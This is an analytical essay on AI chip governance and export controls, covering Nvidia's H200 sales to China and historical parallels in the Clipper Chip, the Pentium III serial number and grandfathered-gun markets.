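*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior commerce official, told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing was now the main obstacle. The technology publication The Information reported that month that Chinese officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200s for training. It said total approvals could be fewer than 200,000 chips, and that officials wanted the companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference.

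The first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, slightly before the September date Fadilpasic gives for lawful shipments. Washington had licensed each company to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from the country.

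About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, its $2.4 billion of licensed sales would average $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000. And if Kessler was right about July, almost the whole stockpile must have arrived within four months. Perhaps Nvidia still owned most of the chips, or Reuters' sources overestimated the number. Even a stockpile a third as large would exceed the number of H200s that the internet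 companies are known to have received.

On 17 November Kress, then standing in for Huang as chief executive, said without explaining why that Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. A day earlier, Washington had restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips abroad. Huang, back in charge, was still defending licensed sales in early December, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. He argued that American restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. That is plausible, but Beijing was also protecting Huawei's market by holding back chips that Washington had already licensed.

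### Who supplies China now

Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to an interview quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). By the first half of 2026 its share had fallen to 34%, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). IDC's figures imply a market of about 2 million chips in those six months. Shipments marked "about" are each maker's share multiplied by that total.

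| Maker | Share | Chips shipped, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (owned by Alibaba) | 7% | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | About 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (owned by Baidu) | 4% | About 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | About 60,000 |
| Others | 19% | About 380,000 |

The five named Chinese makers together had 47% of the market. IDC also tracks six smaller Chinese suppliers, so the total is consistent with the report by Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, that domestic chips had passed half the market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate the market for AI servers, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect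 the domestic share to reach 90%.

Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, or about 530,000 chips. Huawei's rose by at most about 270,000, replacing roughly half of that loss at best. The regulator's summons came between the two half-years, but the drop does not measure the summons' effect, because American restrictions also limited what Nvidia could sell in 2026. In early 2025, Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely for about three months.

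It is also unclear which Nvidia chips IDC counted. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say whether the total includes the banned B200 and B300. Few of the chips can have been H200s, given Kessler's testimony. Smuggling alone is unlikely to account for 678,000 chips in six months, since the middle estimate of chips smuggled in all of 2024 was 140,000. Weaker products that need no licence may make up much of the total.

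Chip counts also make the Chinese makers look stronger than they are. FDD Action estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. By that estimate, Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal fewer than 115,000 of the American ones in computing power. The gap matters most in training. Li reports that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models, and according to AsiaOne's November report on the stockpile, the H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips have yet to match. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad.

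Chinese designers also struggle to get enough chips made. American rules keep TSMC from making advanced AI chips for them, so they rely mainly on Chinese factories, especially those of SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer. Export controls bar SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and since December 2024 the United States has also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In October 2026 resellers were asking about three times as much for an H200 server as a year earlier, which suggests that supply has not caught up with demand.

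This shortage limits how far buyers in other countries could turn to Huawei. Technopolis News expects the American rule on remote use to push some data centres in Asia towards rival chipmakers. In practice, those rivals would have to be Chinese to be outside the reach of American rules, and they would need chips to spare while their own market is short. For now, Huawei can supply much less to foreign customers who distrust Nvidia than its market share at home suggests.

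### Why Chinese buyers switched

There is direct evidence that the state ordered the switch to domestic chips. Officials told companies not to buy H20s, and in 2026 they decided how many H200s each company could import. Beijing also withheld approval for chips that were already in Hong Kong, which would have been unnecessary if Chinese companies had been afraid of the H200.

There is also good evidence that the government used the security concern to support its own chip industry. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. The terms for the H200 fit this view. Officials were willing to allow Nvidia chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but steered companies to domestic chips for inference, where those are good enough. A backdoor would be at least as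 dangerous in training, when the chips hold a company's most valuable data and unreleased models.

The regulator's worry about backdoors may still have been sincere. American lawmakers were proposing to put trackers in exported chips, and a foreign power able to switch off data centres could do serious damage. The condition that most H200s stay outside the mainland would reduce that danger, although it protects Huawei's home market just as well. Worry about backdoors and a wish to help Huawei lead to the same policy in most respects, and only the distinction between training and inference is clearly better explained by the wish to help Huawei.

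Chinese companies also had reason to switch because Nvidia had become an unreliable supplier. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. A company that builds its software around Nvidia's chips risks losing its supply the next time the policy changes. This risk would have existed without any proposal for governance features, and it probably accounts for some of the growth in Huawei's sales.

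The claim that buyers themselves feared the alleged feature has the least support. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is more chips than all makers combined shipped to China in the first half of the year. Beijing could still block delivery, but three of China's largest technology companies would hardly have placed these orders if they thought Nvidia's hardware was spying on them. Chinese companies also sought H200s that had passed through the United States, where anyone worried about tampering would least want them to go.

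The grey market is a further check, because officials do not choose what people buy there. Any tracker that Nvidia had hidden in its chips would be in the smuggled ones too, yet buyers were paying several times the American price for them in autumn 2026. These buyers may be less worried than others, or may think that keeping the chips off the internet makes them safe. As in the worked example, a price set by a few hundred eager buyers is weak evidence about everyone else. A bank or ministry that distrusted Nvidia would have bought from Huawei, and its distrust would not show up in grey-market prices.

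## The Clipper Chip and the Pentium III serial number, 1993–2000

Two American chips of the 1990s openly had control features, whereas nobody has shown publicly that the H20 could track its owner. Buyers could also choose products without those features. The Clipper Chip encrypted telephone calls but left the American government a way to listen. Intel's Pentium III, a processor for personal computers, had a serial number that software could read. Few private buyers wanted Clipper, and Intel dropped the serial number from its next processor, so both are often cited as examples of customers rejecting a feature they distrust.

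### How key escrow worked

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that connected between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone with a matching box. The TSD-3600 used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a common cipher with 56-bit keys. The government feared that criminals would use the box to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, designed a replacement chip, and officials persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy many of the boxes.

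The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the chip on 16 April as part of a "voluntary program". To escrow something is to deposit it with a trusted third party, and in this case the deposit was a key to each chip. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by an expert committee, describes the steps:

1. The factory gave each chip its own permanent secret key, split that key into two parts and deposited one with the Commerce Department and the other with the Treasury.
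2. For each call, the two boxes agreed on a temporary key, which encrypted the conversation.
3. Each chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key and sent the result along with the call, together with its own serial number.
4. Police with a court order for a wiretap read the serial number, obtained both parts of that chip's permanent key, recovered the temporary key and listened to the call.

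Clipper's cipher used 80-bit keys, so an eavesdropper without the escrowed key had to search about 16 million times as many keys as with DES. Flaws in the design could let a user defeat the escrow feature and keep the police from decrypting their communications.

An ordinary buyer therefore got better protection than DES offered against everyone except the government. For a criminal who expected a wiretap, the feature removed most of the reason to buy the device.

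### Who bought Clipper

The government was the main customer for Clipper boxes. *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions 1993), a partly declassified briefing by the FBI director from February 1993, proposed buying 9,000 of them at about $1,000 each, around half the price of the secure telephones that agencies already used. Most of the money would come from a fund of assets that the Justice Department had seized.

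By mid-1994 private customers had bought a little over 1,000 Clipper devices and the government had bought 9,000, according to Justice Department officials. AT&T had estimated a market of 250,000. The figures on private sales come from an article in the trade magazine Infosecurity News, which NetSurfer (1994) copied to a mailing list in *Clipper Costing / NSA ATM Crypto Venture*.

By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 boxes of all types, according to the National Research Council. If 9,000 of these went to the government, private customers had bought at most 6,000, less than 3% of the 250,000 AT&T had hoped for. Blaze, who worked at AT&T at the time, recalls in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* (2008) that most of the government's boxes sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. No other company built a commercial product around the chip.

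These numbers alone do not show that escrow put buyers off, because AT&T also sold versions without it:

| Model | Longest key | Escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 3600D, the 1992 original | 56 bits (DES) | No |
| 3600E, with Clipper | 80 bits | Yes |
| 3600F, for export | 40 bits | No |
| 3600P | 56 bits | No |
| 3600S, with Clipper and the F and P ciphers | 80 bits | Only on calls that used Clipper |

There were at most 6,000 private sales across all models, so the boxes without escrow sold badly too. Price is one likely reason. Shostack (1994), in *Response to NAS Crypto Questions*, reported a price of $1,300 per box, and a secure call needed two. A box was also of little use until the people its owner called had one, which made it hard to find the first buyers.

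The comparison is limited because AT&T recalled the DES model soon after the government announced Clipper, so buyers never got to choose between the original and the Clipper version at similar prices. Of the remaining models, the export version used a cipher that Blaze had heard was "embarassingly" weak. Customers who wanted strong protection without escrow had only the 3600P, which used AT&T's own cipher instead of the familiar DES.

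Some customers may not have known about the escrow, and those customers cannot have refused the box because of it. Shostack found that the manual did not mention Clipper, though it disclaimed responsibility if the government or anyone else tapped the owner's telephone. The National Research Council noted that AT&T's product literature did not feature the chip, and that customers would have had to know enough to ask a knowledgeable salesperson.

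Escrow did not stop the U.S. government from seeking escrowed encryption for its own use. The NSA asked suppliers for 750,000 Fortezza cards, plug-in computer cards with the same cipher and escrow arrangement as Clipper, for the Defense Department's message system. But the National Research Council thought it "highly unlikely" that foreign governments would buy Clipper devices, because the U.S. government had announced that it would have access.

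### What the government hoped for

Officials hoped that a good escrowed product would shrink the market for encryption without escrow. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told a House committee in 1994 that government purchases might lower prices enough to attract the public. That February, the government had made the design a federal standard, although almost all the public comments opposed it.

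The National Research Council distinguished careless criminals, who would use whatever device was handy and might forget that the police could listen, from careful ones, who would look for a device without escrow. Senior officials accepted that they could not stop the careful ones. By their standard, Clipper would have succeeded if it had become common enough for careless criminals to use it.

That required large sales. Stephen Walker, who ran a computer-security company and opposed the plan, estimated what escrow would cost for each wiretap. The police tapped around 5,000 telephones a year out of 500 million, or 0.001%. If AT&T sold 250,000 Clipper telephones and criminals were as likely as anyone else to own one, the police would need escrowed keys two or three times a year. Running the escrow centres would cost about $6 million a year, or $2.4 million for each of those wiretaps. With 25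 million Clipper telephones in use, the cost would fall to $24,000 per wiretap. If criminals avoided Clipper, each successful wiretap would cost even more.

NIST told senators that the standard should stay in force "regardless of its level of adoption within the private sector", because it would still protect the government's own communications. Protecting those communications was a much smaller aim than shrinking the market for other products. By 1996 Clipper was defunct, according to the Crypto Museum, an online collection of cipher machines.

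### The alternatives abroad

Critics argued that Clipper could not work because anyone could get encryption elsewhere. American companies also needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and opponents of both policies counted foreign products to show that the export rules were pointless. Jerry Berman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told a House committee that more than 260 foreign encryption products were on sale, over 80 of them stronger than anything American companies could export (*EFF's Jerry Berman testimony*, 1994).

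A later survey, by researchers at George Washington University in 1999, found more foreign encryption products, with 805 from 35 countries, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016).

The increase from 260 to 805 exaggerates the growth if later researchers searched harder. The early count also came from a group that wanted looser export rules. But even the lower figure shows that a careful buyer had a choice. The surveys do not measure how many people used these products, or how many of the products encrypted telephone calls. The 1999 survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues), reported the fastest growth in products for email and private networks. Clipper had far more substitutes for encrypting files than for encrypting calls.

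### What the Pentium III serial number did

In January 1999 Intel announced that each Pentium III would have a 96-bit serial number. The first 32 bits identified the type of processor, and the other 64 distinguished individual chips. Any program could read the number with a standard instruction. In a technical note for programmers, Intel (1999) suggested using it to track a company's computers, control access to files and help confirm a user's identity. The company also promoted it as a safeguard for online shopping.

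Privacy groups saw that websites could use the number to follow people across the internet, by combining their records into a profile of a computer's owner. Junkbusters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Privacy International announced a boycott on 25 January. Jason Catlett, the president of Junkbusters, called the feature "toxic to privacy" in CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999).

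The dispute then became about whether the serial number should be on by default. Intel had planned to leave it on and supply software to turn it off, but the number would come back on every time the computer restarted. On the day the boycott began, Intel reversed the default, so users who wanted the feature would have to turn it on.

The reversal was limited because the chip still started with the number readable. Software had to turn the number off after each restart, and no program could then turn it back on until the next restart. Intel therefore depended on computer makers to install that software. In CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999), Catlett accused Intel of "sleight of hand", since computer makers had always controlled the default. Intel replied that every maker would have the software, on the hard drive or on a disc in the box.

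IBM, Dell, Gateway and Compaq went further and said they would disable the serial number in the firmware that starts the computer, according to *Computer Makers Join Forces on Privacy Problem* (1999), but the boycott continued.

In spring 2000 Intel decided to leave the serial number out of its next processor, which it sold as the Pentium 4. A management committee had heard objections from Intel's marketing, privacy and engineering staff. An Intel source said the gains from including it did not outweigh "the bad rep it would give us" (McCullagh, 2000, *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*).

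An Intel spokesman denied that pressure from privacy groups had killed the number but conceded "an element of negativity", according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000). Another spokesman said that security companies had not taken it up. Microsoft had never used it and knew of no software company that had. Bad publicity and lack of adoption are compatible explanations, because a feature that earned Intel nothing was not worth even modest bad publicity.

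### The Chinese warning

China's government also objected. In August 1999 the army newspaper PLA Daily reported that the Ministry of Information Industry had told Chinese computer makers to disable the serial number, according to a translation of Cao (1999), in *The Wolf Has Come*. Government offices, banks, telecommunications companies and the military had to disable it on any Pentium III computer they bought, and even then could use the machine only on its own or on an internal network. The article also called for a Chinese operating system, since most of the country's computers ran on Intel chips and Microsoft Windows.

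This episode closely resembles the H20 dispute. In both cases a Chinese ministry or regulator warned about an American chip's tracking function while the country was trying to build its own technology. But officials in 1999 did not tell agencies to stop buying Intel processors. An Intel spokesman told Tech Monitor that, as far as he knew, the company could still sell Pentium III systems to the Chinese government with the number disabled. China had no domestic processor that could readily replace Intel's in 1999, but by 2025 it had Huawei's chips and could turn the H20 away.

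### Cost or distrust

Neither feature made products much more expensive or slower for ordinary buyers. AT&T quoted the government about $1,000 a box whether it contained DES or Clipper, and reading a serial number does not slow a processor down. If buyers refused the features, they must have disliked how the features might later affect them.

For the campaigners, this is clearly what happened. Turning the serial number off by default should have satisfied most of them if exposure had been their only complaint. But ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), a letter from the civil-liberties group to Intel's chief executive, objected to the feature "whether the default is on or off". Websites might come to expect or require the number, which would force users to turn it on.

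Clipper's opponents similarly worried that a voluntary chip would become mandatory. When the White House announced the chip, its question-and-answer sheet did not rule out legal limits on stronger encryption, calling the matter a "fundamental policy question" for a later review. Officials afterwards insisted they had no such plan. David Farber, a telecommunications professor, still wanted Congress to "weld into law" a guarantee that Clipper would stay voluntary. The National Research Council agreed that no administration could bind its successors, and noted that wide use of escrow would make a later ban on other encryption easier to enforce.

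There is much less evidence that ordinary buyers shared this distrust. Private customers mostly ignored Clipper boxes, but they also ignored AT&T's other encryption boxes, and most people in 1994 did not encrypt their calls at all. A buyer could avoid Clipper by doing nothing. The serial number came inside a processor that people wanted for other reasons, so avoiding it meant buying an older Intel chip or one from a rival such as AMD.

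Intel's share price rose slightly on the day the boycott began and by about 3% on 18 February, when newspapers were still covering the dispute. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that investors did not expect a large loss of sales.

Distrust therefore hurt Intel mainly through organisations. Campaigners embarrassed the company, computer makers disabled the number to avoid trouble with their customers, and a foreign government imposed conditions on its use. Intel retreated without losing large numbers of buyers. Distrust of AI chips may likewise affect government procurement rules and the decisions of a few large cloud companies well before it affects total sales.

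### Where the comparison with AI chips holds and fails

The public comments on Clipper and the National Research Council's view of foreign governments support Nvidia's claim that the chip undermined users' confidence. The sales figures are weak evidence for it, because the boxes without built-in access also sold badly.

Clipper also gave the government access to what people said. A location check reveals only where a chip is, so the Pentium III serial number is the closer parallel. A company worried about Washington reading its data would have less reason to refuse a location check than Clipper, provided it believed the check did nothing else. The disputes over the serial number's default setting and the H20 were about whether that kind of belief was justified.

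The encryption case differs from AI chips most in supply. Once someone has written a good encryption program, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and by 1994 more than 260 foreign encryption products were on sale. In the worked example's terms, the supply of ungoverned goods was unlimited, so the premium was close to zero and any careful evader could switch. Leading AI accelerators come from a few designers and factories, and Huawei cannot yet meet demand even in China. A buyer who distrusts a governed AI chip has to accept a worse one, pay a smuggler or wait, so the same amount of distrust should drive away fewer buyers than it would in a software market.

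The evaders would also be more careful. Clipper's supporters counted on careless criminals using an escrowed telephone for convenience, but few people who arrange to move a $3 million server across a border are careless. A governance feature on AI chips would have to work against careful evaders, which it can do only if ungoverned chips remain scarce.

The serial number could not have worked against evaders because, as Schneier (1999) pointed out in *Intel's Processor ID*, a website that asked for the number could not tell whether the computer's software had sent the real one. Evaders would fake it, while less informed users would lose their privacy. The signed replies in a location check are meant to prevent this kind of forgery.

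Schneier thought the serial number had one good use, identifying stolen processors, but Intel had said it would not pursue this. Thieves were hijacking lorries full of processors, and a public list of stolen serial numbers would let manufacturers and customers check a chip before buying it. He expected this to destroy the market for stolen processors. A register of exported AI chips is a similar idea, but Schneier's list relies on buyers who do not want stolen goods, whereas the buyer of a smuggled B300 generally knows that it is smuggled. A register would be more help to the honest customers of a dishonest reseller, who could check a server before paying for it.

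Intel was also free to abandon the serial number when the publicity turned bad, but a chipmaker under a legal mandate would not have that choice. Turning the serial number off kept Pentium III computers on sale in China, but turning off a location check would defeat its purpose. A chipmaker that lost foreign customers over a mandatory feature would have to persuade the Commerce Department to accept another mechanism, such as audits, or to grant a waiver.

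## Grandfathered guns under the US bans of 1986 and 1994

Buyers who disliked Clipper or the Pentium III serial number could choose another product. A law that requires governance features only in new AI chips would also leave buyers the old chips, and American gun law shows how such an exemption can affect prices. Congress has twice banned new guns of a certain kind while letting people keep and sell existing ones. In 1986 it closed the civilian market to new machine guns, which keep firing while the trigger is held. In 1994 it banned new "assault weapons", a group of semi-automatic guns (which reload themselves but fire one bullet per trigger pull) with military-style features. Prices of the exempt guns jumped both times. The premium on assault weapons mostly disappeared within two years, but the premium on machine guns has grown for four decades.

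### What the 1994 law left on sale

The law took effect on 13 September 1994 and was to last ten years. It banned nine groups of guns by name, and any other semi-automatic with two or more listed features, such as a folding stock, a bayonet mount or a flash hider. It also banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. A magazine is the container that feeds cartridges into a gun.

Assault weapons and large magazines made before the 1994 ban took effect remained legal to own and sell. In *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, a study for the Justice Department, Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) estimated that the exempt stock included more than 1.5 million assault weapons and about 25 million large magazines. Early drafts of the bill would have made owners register later sales of exempt guns, and would have banned "substantial substitutes" as well as exact copies. Legislators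 dropped both provisions to win votes.

Gunmakers could therefore sell near-copies of the banned guns. Colt took the flash hider, threaded barrel and bayonet mount off its AR-15, the civilian version of the army's M16 rifle, and sold the result as the Match Target. Intratec removed two features from its TEC-9, the assault weapon that police most often found in crimes, and called the new pistol the AB-10, for "after ban". Both new guns still accepted the old large magazines.

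### Prices and output around the deadline

In *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, Roth and Koper (1999) evaluated the law's first two years for the Justice Department. They took prices from distributors' advertisements in the trade paper Shotgun News and output from federal production records. They measured criminal use by counting police requests to ATF, the federal firearms agency, to trace a gun to its first retail sale.

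Prices of AR-15s and their copies at least doubled in the year before the 1994 ban. After the law took effect, they fell to near their 1992 level and stayed there until at least mid-1996. Prices of SWD pistols rose 47% and then fell 20%, ending about 18% above where they started. Prices of Davis and Lorcin pistols, two cheap brands that the law did not cover, hardly changed.

Dealers and collectors had bought guns expecting the banned ones to become valuable collectors' items. Manufacturers responded by raising output of five groups of assault weapons and their legal near-copies from an average of 91,000 a year in 1989–1993 to about 204,000 in 1994. The extra 113,000 guns were more than a normal year's supply. Output of Davis and Lorcin pistols fell by 35% over the same period, so a general boom in gun sales cannot explain the surge.

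Guns hardly age, so by the hoarding condition in the worked example, speculators needed prices to rise only enough to cover interest. They still did badly, and anyone who bought an AR-15 at the peak lost about half the money.

Koper and colleagues found a much smaller rise when they used annual prices from the *Blue Book of Gun Values*, a standard price guide. Adjusted for inflation, assault rifle prices rose 16% in 1994 and another 13% in 1995, then returned to their earlier level in 1996 and stayed there until 1999. Assault pistol prices showed no significant change during the 1990s. The two sets of figures are compatible if the peak was brief, because an annual average smooths out a spike of a few months. In early 1994, for example, SWD pistols sold for about 83% of their eventual peak price, and by late 1995 they were down to 79% of it. The *Blue Book* figures also average several makes,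 and most of the rise in rifle prices came from Colt.

### Who held the extra guns

More assault weapons existed after the 1994 ban than before it, but fewer turned up in crime at first. Police requests to trace them fell 20%, from 4,077 in 1994 to 3,268 in 1995. Trace requests for all guns fell 11%, so requests for assault weapons fell by about 10% relative to the total.

Roth and Koper suggest that the extra guns were sitting in the storerooms of dealers and collectors. Criminals tend to use recently bought guns, and high prices diverted new ones to speculators. Assault weapons also fell by 14% as a share of stolen semi-automatics. This suggests that owners weren't selling them to criminals off the books, because some would have reported the guns stolen to cover the sale.

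The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. It covers little more than a year, and police requested traces for only a small, unrepresentative share of the guns they seized. Records of all guns recovered in St. Louis and Boston avoid that sampling problem, and they agree with the trace data. Assault weapons' share of recovered guns fell by 29% in St. Louis and 24% in Boston, though they were already rare in both cities.

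Because prices had collapsed, the researchers expected disappointed speculators to sell and criminal use to recover from around 1996. Their follow-up found little sign of this. Across six cities, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72% after the ban, depending on the city and the years covered. Pistols accounted for most of the decline.

Rifles showed no clear decline in police records, which often did not distinguish pre-ban rifles from their legal near-copies. Production of AR-15-type rifles fell by half after the ban but was higher in 1999 than in 1994. Buyers of assault pistols seem to have been less willing to accept near-copies. Production of those pistols fell by 80% and kept falling, and the manufacturer Intratec went out of business after 1999.

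Foreign guns also filled part of the gap. Imports of semi-automatic rifles that accept large military magazines, including legal versions of the AK-47, rose from about 19,000 in 1991 to 191,000 in 1993, then dropped because of an embargo on Chinese guns. In 1998 the government banned imports of 58 such models, and Koper and colleagues think this may have helped American near-copies recover.

### Old magazines from abroad

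The ban on large magazines affected more guns than the ban on assault weapons, because many ordinary pistols accept large magazines. Koper and colleagues tracked the magazines' advertised prices, adjusted for inflation. Prices for handgun magazines rose by nearly 50% in 1994 and by another 56% in 1995, and in 1998 they were still nearly 80% higher than in 1993. Prices for rifle magazines also rose steeply in 1994, but by 1998 they had returned to roughly their pre-ban level.

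The exempt supply kept growing after the ban because importers could bring in foreign magazines made before it. They imported 4.8 million from 1994 to 2000, including 3.7 million in 1999. The government approved imports of 47.2 million over those years, though importers may have asked for more than they expected to bring in. Importers had to certify that the magazines predated the ban, but officials could hardly check this.

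The effect on crime was correspondingly weak. In the four places with usable records, police found large magazines on a steady or rising share of crime guns until at least the late 1990s. In Milwaukee, guns with large magazines rose from 21% of those recovered in murder investigations before the ban to 32% in 1995–1998. Criminals who gave up assault weapons could get much the same firepower from an ordinary pistol with a large magazine made before the ban.

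### The closed register of 1986

Since 1934, federal law had required machine gun owners to register their guns and pay a $200 tax on each sale. The law of 19 May 1986 closed the register to new civilian guns. Manufacturers can still make machine guns for government agencies, for export and as samples for dealers, but private buyers can get only those registered before that date.

Before the 1986 ban, an M16, which can fire automatically, sold for within $100 of the price of a semi-automatic AR-15, according to the gun magazine Recoil. Manufacturers who knew the deadline was coming worked overtime to register guns, but prices still doubled overnight, according to Iannamico, who writes for the magazine Small Arms Review.

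Iannamico also reports that an M16 cost about $500 in the mid-1980s and that dealers' advertisements for new ones averaged $2,100 in 1992. AR-15s cost between $825 and $1,325 around that time, so the premium for automatic fire had grown from at most about 25% to between 60% and 155%. LSB Auctions' *Fully Transferable Colt M16 Full Auto Machine Gun .223 5.56mm NATO Rifle* records a sale at $31,025, apparently in April 2026, judging by the lot number. That is about 62 times the mid-1980s price, or roughly twenty times after inflation.

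Other models have risen at a similar pace, according to price-guide figures that Davies (2018), in *This Machine Gun Merchant Sold Hundreds of Fully Automatic Weapons Last Year*, reports:

| Gun | Earlier price | Later price | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colt M16 | $2,100 (1992) | $31,025 (2026) | 8% |
| Thompson M1 ("Tommy gun") | About $9,000 (2004) | Almost $27,000 (2017) | 9% |
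| Heckler & Koch MP5 | Almost $12,000 (2003) | $42,000 (2017) | 9% |
| MAC-10 | Less than half the later price (2011) | Over $8,000 (2017) | At least 12% |

The growth rate in the M16 row is approximate because it is based on a typical dealer's price for a new gun and the price of an old one at a single auction. At the 8% interest rate in the worked example, most of these guns rose in price roughly enough to cover the cost of holding them. Davies found that some buyers treated them purely as investments. A few guns stayed at the dealer's premises until the price had risen enough to sell.

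The register also gives an unusually good count of the exempt stock. *Small Arms Review* reported an official total of 182,619 machine guns that civilians could buy. About ten years later, in February 2016, the total was 175,977, according to ATF figures that a trade group obtained and the news site The Truth About Guns published. The stock had shrunk by less than 4% in about a decade, although errors in ATF's records could account for some of the change. The register listed another 297,667 machine guns that civilians could not buy because of the 1986 cut-off. Collectors were therefore paying for the legal right to own an automatic weapon, since the weapons were not scarce.

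This right can even attach to a small part, such as an auto sear, which makes a semi-automatic rifle fire automatically and which the government counts as a machine gun by itself. AR-15 sears once sold for as little as $29, and few people thought it worth registering one and paying a $200 tax. A registered sear now costs about as much as a complete M16, because its owner can move it between AR-type rifles, including ones made long after 1986.

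Fixed supply is not the only reason for the high prices, which Iannamico attributes mostly to the internet. Before the internet, many Americans believed that civilians could not own machine guns, and sellers had to find buyers through printed advertisements. Films and new accessories also raised demand for particular models. The MAC-10 and its relatives cost less than $200 new in the 1980s, and some now sell for five-figure sums, largely because one company began to sell parts that make them easier to shoot. Manufacturers usually meet growing demand by making more of a product, which limits the rise in price, but nobody can add a civilian machine gun to the register.

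### Why one premium collapsed and the other grew

Manufacturers rushed to produce before the deadline in both 1986 and 1994, so the rush alone does not explain the difference. But few people wanted machine guns in 1986, and the $200 tax was more than some of the guns cost. That left fewer than 200,000 machine guns that civilians could trade, by later counts, though one dealer told Davies there were 250,000 in 1986. The 1994 law exempted more than 1.5 million assault weapons, including a surplus that speculators soon wanted to sell.

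The availability of legal near-copies probably mattered more. In 1997 a buyer who wanted an AR-15 could get a new rifle that fired the same ammunition just as fast from the same magazines. A pre-ban rifle was worth more only to someone who wanted a flash hider or bayonet mount, which the new rifles lacked. A new semi-automatic is a much poorer substitute for a machine gun, so the price of a grandfathered machine gun can rise to whatever the keenest collectors will pay.

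Magazines help to separate the effects of supply and substitutes because the same law covered them from the same day:

| Exempt goods | Close legal substitute | Supply after the deadline | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles | Yes | Large surplus | Gone by 1996 |
| Rifle magazines | No | Military surplus and imports | Mostly gone by 1998 |
| Handgun magazines | No | Tight at first, then growing | Still nearly 80% above the 1993 price in 1998 |
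| Machine guns | No | Fixed and slowly shrinking | Growing for 40 years |

A lasting premium on exempt goods seems to require both a shortage of them and no good legal alternative. A ten-round magazine is a poor substitute for a thirty-round one, but the premium on rifle magazines disappeared because old ones were plentiful. Some handgun makers were close to running out of large magazines by 1995, and prices for those magazines stayed high. Koper and colleagues' price data end before the large imports of 1999, which may have lowered those prices.

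The premium on machine guns could last so long because guns age slowly. A well-kept M16 from 1985 fires as fast as one made this year, and collectors can expect to sell it decades later. Ageing cannot explain why the two premiums moved in opposite directions, because it is slow for guns of all kinds.

The 1994 law was also due to expire after ten years, so anyone who paid extra for an exempt rifle knew that Congress might let the ban lapse, as it did in September 2004. The 1986 cut-off is permanent unless Congress changes it, and a rule that ATF proposed in 2026 still applies it.

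### What carries over to AI chips

AI chips lose their usefulness much faster than guns. Nvidia's A100 lost most of its value in under six years, so a premium on a fixed stock of ungoverned chips would have a few years to grow, compared with forty for machine guns. Better software could extend the life of old chips, as new parts did for the MAC-10. But owners could not transfer an old chip's exemption to a new chip, whereas the owner of a registered sear can move it into a new rifle.

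Whether a governed chip is a close legal substitute for an old one depends on the buyer. For an ordinary buyer, a chip with location verification is like the post-ban Colt, which does the same work as the original and differs only in a feature most people hardly notice. An evader would see it as a semi-automatic offered to someone who wants a machine gun. If 1994 is a guide, ordinary buyers would not keep the price of old chips high for long, and any lasting premium would come from evaders. If the trade associations' broad claim is right, however, ordinary buyers would also see a governed chip as a poor substitute.

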